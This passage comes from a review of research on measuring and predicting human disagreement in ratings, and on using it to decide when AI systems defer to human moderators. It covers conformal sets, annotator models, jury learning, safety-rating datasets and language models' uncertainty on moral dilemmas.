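Consulting several people about everything would be expensive, so the system would need to predict where opinions divide. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) recommends assigning more annotators to items that are likely to split opinion. Its models' predictions correlated moderately with the observed variation in ratings, but they often underestimated disagreement on items where people held opposing views. A system relying on such predictions could therefore miss some of the cases where consultation matters most.

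*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) reports Ruth Chang's proposal that a machine should halt and wait for human input when it faces a hard choice. In her view, the reasons that the world supplies have run out in such choices. If she is right, the person has no hidden correct answer to give, and the machine should wait because the choice is the person's to make. That is a good reason to ask the user about her father's letters even if the robot could predict her answer 97% of the time, but it doesn't settle how much say her brother should have. The paper objects that keeping a human involved often defeats the purpose of automation, and that arbitrary picking is sometimes acceptable in a hard choice.

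### A large set as a warning

A more cautious approach is to give up the guarantee for value-laden questions and treat a large prediction set as a sign that a case needs attention. This avoids claiming that any one answer is right. The approach would still be useful if sets tended to be larger where people disagree.

*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) used two collections of images with labels from many people to test whether a model's uncertainty rises with human disagreement, and found that it largely does not. The correlation between a single model's uncertainty and human disagreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.55. On some images, several models all agreed although people were divided. Uncertainty followed disagreement more closely on the collection whose training labels came from votes by several annotators.

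A large set is therefore worth investigating, though it may only mean that the model can't identify something people recognise easily, such as a blurred photo. A singleton is poor evidence that people agree. The paper recommends checking a model's uncertainty against cases that several people have labelled before relying on it. The calibration method needs checking too. In the 70/30 example with majority labels, every set is a singleton, so a large set would never appear as a warning, although the raw scores of 0.70 and 0.30 would have shown the disagreement on every post.

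## What records of human disagreement show

To check whether a system is unsure about the same cases that divide people, researchers need data that include each person's answer. Many experiments use only one label per case even when several people judged it, as Mozannar and Sontag did when they tested learning to defer on tweets.

### Deferral on hate speech

Mozannar and Sontag used 24,783 tweets from a collection by Davidson and others. Several crowd workers had marked each tweet as hate speech, offensive language or neither, and the majority's choice became the label. The expert in the experiment was a simulation whose accuracy depended on whether a language model classed the tweet as African-American English (AAE). It gave the recorded label with probability p on AAE tweets and q on other tweets, and otherwise picked one of the three labels at random. With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, it matches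 the label on 83% of AAE tweets and 93% of the others.

The classifier alone was right on 89.5% of tweets. With this expert, the combined system reached 92.9%, compared with 92.4% for the method that compares confidence and 93.2% for a rule that was given p, q and each tweet's dialect.

Deferral made the system less fair with one simulated expert and fairer with another. The classifier alone wrongly flagged harmless AAE tweets more often than other harmless tweets, with a gap of 23 percentage points. When Mozannar and Sontag added an expert who was 90% accurate on both groups (p = q = 0.9) and had a gap of 3 points, the confidence method's gap grew to 45 points. With an expert who was less accurate on non-AAE tweets (p = 0.9, q = 0.75), the gap shrank from 23 points to 15. Their own method's gap was not significantly smaller than the confidence method's.

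Deferral can widen the gap in error rates between groups if it mainly helps one of them. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 50 of 100 harmless tweets in African American English (AAE) and 27 of 100 other harmless tweets. If the expert corrects 3 of the errors on AAE tweets and 25 of the errors on other tweets, the system still wrongly flags 47 AAE tweets and 2 others, and the gap grows from 23 to 45 percentage points.

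The simulated expert makes errors only at random, so the experiment can't represent a moderator who consistently reads some tweets differently from the crowd. Suppose a moderator who speaks AAE recognises a joke between friends that most crowd workers called offensive. Her answer counts as an error in the system loss, and the rejector learns to send her fewer tweets of that kind. The fairness figures have the same weakness, because a harmless tweet counts as offensive in them if the crowd labelled it that way.

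*Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (2021) replaced the simulated experts with 170 real people who labelled posts. Their average accuracy, again measured as agreement with the recorded label, was 76% on AAE posts and 78% on the others, but the gap for individuals was larger on average. Ninety-two people did better on the non-AAE posts, by an average of 8.5 points, and 75 did better on the AAE posts, by an average of 7.1 points. Some of these differences would arise by chance.

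### A hundred opinions on each conversation

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more opinions per case. In the conversations they used, people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. For one part of the data, 123 raters in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations. The researchers discarded 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 judgements of every conversation. (The other part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from 173 raters in India and the United States.)

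Each rater answered 16 questions on topics such as harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation and politics. A "yes" to any question counted as that rater judging the conversation "unsafe". Just over 60% of the judgements were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

A trust and safety expert also judged each conversation, and five other experts checked the verdict. The expert's verdict differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% the reverse. So if a system produced only singletons, and 90% of them contained the crowd's verdict, between 56% and 76% would contain the expert's.

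The experts write the guidelines for raters, so they may have disagreed with the crowd because they applied rules the crowd did not know, rather than because their values differed. Aroyo and colleagues chose provocative conversations, so people probably disagree less about everyday chats.

Raters in the same group also disagreed with one another, and which racial group agreed most depends on the measure. By one measure, Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other racial groups did. By two others, White raters agreed the most and multiracial raters the least. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some demographic characteristics influence views of safety more than others, and that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from rater error. One of their reasons for discarding a rater was giving every conversation the same label, which is usually a sign of carelessness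 but could also be the rater's honest opinion.

### A model of each annotator

A classifier's ordinary confidence can be a poor guide to human disagreement. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) examined comments that Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, had scored at 0.9 or higher. Participants disagreed with the classification in half of the cases.

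Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, tried to predict the disagreement directly. They used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had marked as hate speech or not, with about three annotators per post. Their network processes the text once and then has a separate output for each annotator, so it can predict how all 18 would have voted. Its uncertainty is the variance of those votes:

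(number of "yes" votes × number of "no" votes) / (number of votes)²

An even split gives the maximum of 0.25, while 16 votes against 2 give about 0.10.

This measure followed the recorded disagreement more closely than either the softmax score or a common method that switches off random parts of the network and measures how the output changes. It averaged 0.170 when the network got the majority label wrong, compared with 0.049 when the network was right. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest using it to send posts to human moderators. A few errors would still get through, because in those cases the predicted votes were nearly unanimous but wrong. The method adds little training time, taking 22.3 minutes instead of 20.5.

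The match with human disagreement was far from perfect. The researchers also trained a model to predict disagreement directly, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the annotators' disagreement, about the same as the model with one output per annotator. But three annotators give only a rough measure of disagreement. If 30% of people would call a post hate speech, three randomly chosen annotators will all agree 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), and the post will look uncontroversial. Even a model that predicted the true 30% could not match such records closely. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, cite advice to use at least 12 to 15 annotators per item.

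Modelling annotators separately can also raise a system's confidence on the posts that divide them. Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) found in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* that models trained on one combined label per text had low confidence where annotators disagreed, and that training on the separate labels increased it. They regard this as an improvement, and it is one for predicting individuals. A model may be 95% sure that one annotator would call a post hateful and 95% sure that another would not. But a developer who averages those two confidences will conclude that the post is an easy case. To find posts for human review, she has to look at how much the predicted votes differ.

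### Predicted juries

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used a larger dataset, in which 17,280 people rated 107,620 social media comments for toxicity, with five people rating each comment. If any rating above zero counts as "toxic", annotators disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time.

The model combines representations of the comment, the individual annotator, and the groups to which that annotator belongs. This lets it predict how each person would rate a new comment, even though most annotators had rated only 20 comments. On a scale from 0 to 4, its predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels.

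The operator then specifies a jury, for example twelve people with equal numbers of men and women. The system draws many juries that fit this description, predicts each juror's vote and reports the median outcome. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

To test the method, Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries. The chosen juries had 2.9 times as many non-White jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the data would have supplied by default, and they changed the verdict on 14% of comments. Because the juries were simulated, the 14% measures how much the choice of jurors affects the model's output, not whether people would be more satisfied with the new decisions.

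The system also reports how many of the sampled juries reached each verdict, but these counts understate how much individuals disagree. If 70% of a group find a comment toxic, about 88% of twelve-person juries drawn from that group will have a majority for "toxic". A platform that wants to defer divisive comments to human reviewers should therefore use the individual votes, which the system displays.

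### Conformal sets on subjective labels

Villate-Castillo and colleagues apply conformal prediction to annotator disagreement. Their network predicts whether a comment is toxic and how much annotators would disagree about it. Conformal prediction then gives a set of labels for the first prediction and a range of values for the second. Moderators choose how much disagreement triggers a review. The researchers report that learning both tasks together improved calibration and the review process compared with separate models.

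This gives the guarantee a target even when there is no right verdict. Whether a comment is acceptable may be a matter of values, but how much a particular pool of annotators disagreed about it is a fact. The range either contains that level of disagreement or misses it, so the miss rate has a clear meaning. The range still describes only people like those in the pool, and a moderator who receives the comment has to decide it by some other standard.

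Published coverage figures for different groups of raters are hard to find. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports coverage by group on CivilComments, a collection of online comments, but its 16 groups are based on the people a comment mentions and the comment's label. With an average of 4,000 calibration comments per group, coverage was close to the target for most groups. A platform could use such figures to check whether its prediction sets work as well for comments about women as for comments about Muslims, but not to learn how often the sets contain the labels that women or Muslims would give.

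*The Ghost Annotator* comes closer because it compares models with groups of annotators, though it measures similarity instead of coverage. It tested four open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters on four collections of comments. The models' uncertainty generally rose with human disagreement. But when a model chose a label that none of the annotators had chosen, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones. A deferral rule based on confidence would tend to miss these cases.

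The paper also reports that models are consistently least similar to young men from sub-Saharan Africa. For each group, the researchers computed the share of members among the quarter of annotators most similar to the model, so 25% would be neutral. The share for these men was about 21% to 22% when the researchers built the models' profiles from three of the collections. With 169 men in the group, chance would often move the share by 3 points, so this is weak evidence of a bias. On the fourth collection, which the men themselves had rated, the share ranged from 13% to 27% depending on the model.

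### Language models and moral dilemmas

*MoralChoice*, a survey of invented scenarios, tests whether language models become less certain when a moral choice is harder. It has 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, each with one good and one bad action, and 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, each with two unattractive actions. In an example that *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) reprints, a driver has hit a deer and can either leave it injured on the road or kill it to end its pain.

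*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) gave the survey to 28 models. In the low-ambiguity scenarios, most chose the commonsense action. In the high-ambiguity scenarios, most were very uncertain, which is what a deferral system needs. But several small models were uncertain even in low-ambiguity scenarios, and some others had clear preferences in most of the high-ambiguity ones. Some models also changed their answers when the researchers reworded the question, so part of the measured uncertainty came from the wording.

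These models are now several generations old, and the evidence for newer ones is thinner and less encouraging. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave people and language models the same choices between patients and allowed both to be undecided. People often declined to choose when the considerations were closely balanced, but the models almost never did. A model might still have assigned similar probabilities to the two patients, and a system with access to those probabilities could have detected the uncertainty, though a user who read only the answer could not.

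The format of a question can also hide doubt. The prompt in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) instructs the model to call a person's behaviour either acceptable or unacceptable and then explain why. A model that is unsure which to choose can show this only in its explanation, or by answering differently when researchers repeat the question.

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) has more recent figures, though for marking students' work instead of moral questions. Three small commercial models stated how confident they were in each mark:

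| Model | Confidence when human markers agreed | Confidence when they were split |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.909 | 0.833 |
| Gemini Lite | 0.994 | 0.980 |
| GPT Nano | 0.824 | 0.769 |

All three models were less confident where people disagreed, so their confidence partly reflects human disagreement. But with a fixed cut-off of 0.7, every model would still decide the average split case without asking a human. A developer would have to set a separate cut-off for each model, using cases that several people had marked. For Gemini Lite, the two averages are so close that a useful cut-off may be hard to find. Results could also differ for moral questions, because people judging a dilemma don't work to a common standard as markers usually do.

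### Error, missing facts and differing values

Two people may give different labels because one of them made a mistake, because they lack a fact and have guessed differently, or because they care about different things. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" if it comes from errors or unclear guidelines and "signal" if it comes from personal beliefs and experience. Asking again and supplying facts can help to separate these causes:

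| Cause of disagreement | Same person asked again | Everyone given the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Answer often changes | Little effect |
| Missing context | Answer may stay the same | People move towards agreement |
| Differing values | Answer mostly stays the same | Disagreement remains |

Repeated answers make it possible to estimate how much disagreement is stable. Suppose everyone has a settled opinion but sometimes gives the opposite answer by mistake. Let s be the rate at which people contradict themselves when asked twice, and D the rate at which two people disagree. If mistakes are independent and equally common for everyone, the rate at which their settled opinions differ is

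(D − s) / (1 − 2s)

For the toxicity ratings used by Gordon and colleagues, D is about 0.36. If we take s to be the 10% to 18% that Boerstler and colleagues found for controversial kidney choices, between 28% and 33% of pairs of people would hold different settled opinions, and mistakes would explain only a small part of the disagreement. This is a rough illustration, since people may be more or less consistent about toxicity than about kidneys.

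Disagreement deconvolution, an earlier method by Gordon and others, makes this kind of correction to a classifier's test results. It estimates each annotator's stable opinion and scores the classifier against that, according to *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023). *Jury Learning* reports that on one toxicity task, the method lowered a standard score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.95 to 0.73. The classifier predicted the majority's view well but agreed much less well with individual annotators.

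*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) used a design that can separate careless answers from changes of mind. It asked 1,410 people to choose between kidney patients in five sessions, up to three days apart, and repeated six of the choices both within each session and across sessions. If a person contradicts herself as often within a session as between sessions, the cause is probably noise. If she is consistent within each session but not between them, her view has probably changed. (She might also remember her earlier answer and repeat it, which would make her look more consistent within the session than she is.)

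Asking people the same question again does not show whether their answers are right. Someone who misunderstood the instructions will repeat the same mistake, which will look like a difference in values. A person who is torn between the options will waver, and her answers will look careless. Easy pairs, like those Boerstler and colleagues included, help distinguish indecision from carelessness, because a careless person would waver on them too.

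A researcher could measure how much missing context matters by showing a random half of the raters only the comment and the other half the whole conversation. For example, a chess player might write "you're dead tomorrow" to an opponent the day before a match. Raters who see only the message may disagree about whether it is a threat, while most of those who know about the match will call it a joke. A system should retrieve the conversation around such a message before asking a moderator to review it.

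Context can also reveal differences in values that raters' lack of information had hidden. For example, raters may want to know whether the author of a comment containing a slur belongs to the group it insults. If they learn that the author does, some may find the comment acceptable, while others may object to the slur whoever uses it. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) studies slurs reclaimed by the groups they insult, and starts from the hypothesis that agreement is low even within those groups.

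That possibility is a problem for methods that use group membership to decide which disagreements are sincere. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that removes unreliable labels but keeps systematic differences between groups of annotators. On artificial data, where the researchers knew the correct labels, the model recovered them better than traditional ways of combining votes. Real groups may be less uniform than those in the artificial data. If a woman consistently disagrees with most raters of her own background, such a model could treat her as unreliable and reduce the influence of her labels, even if she would give the same answers every time.
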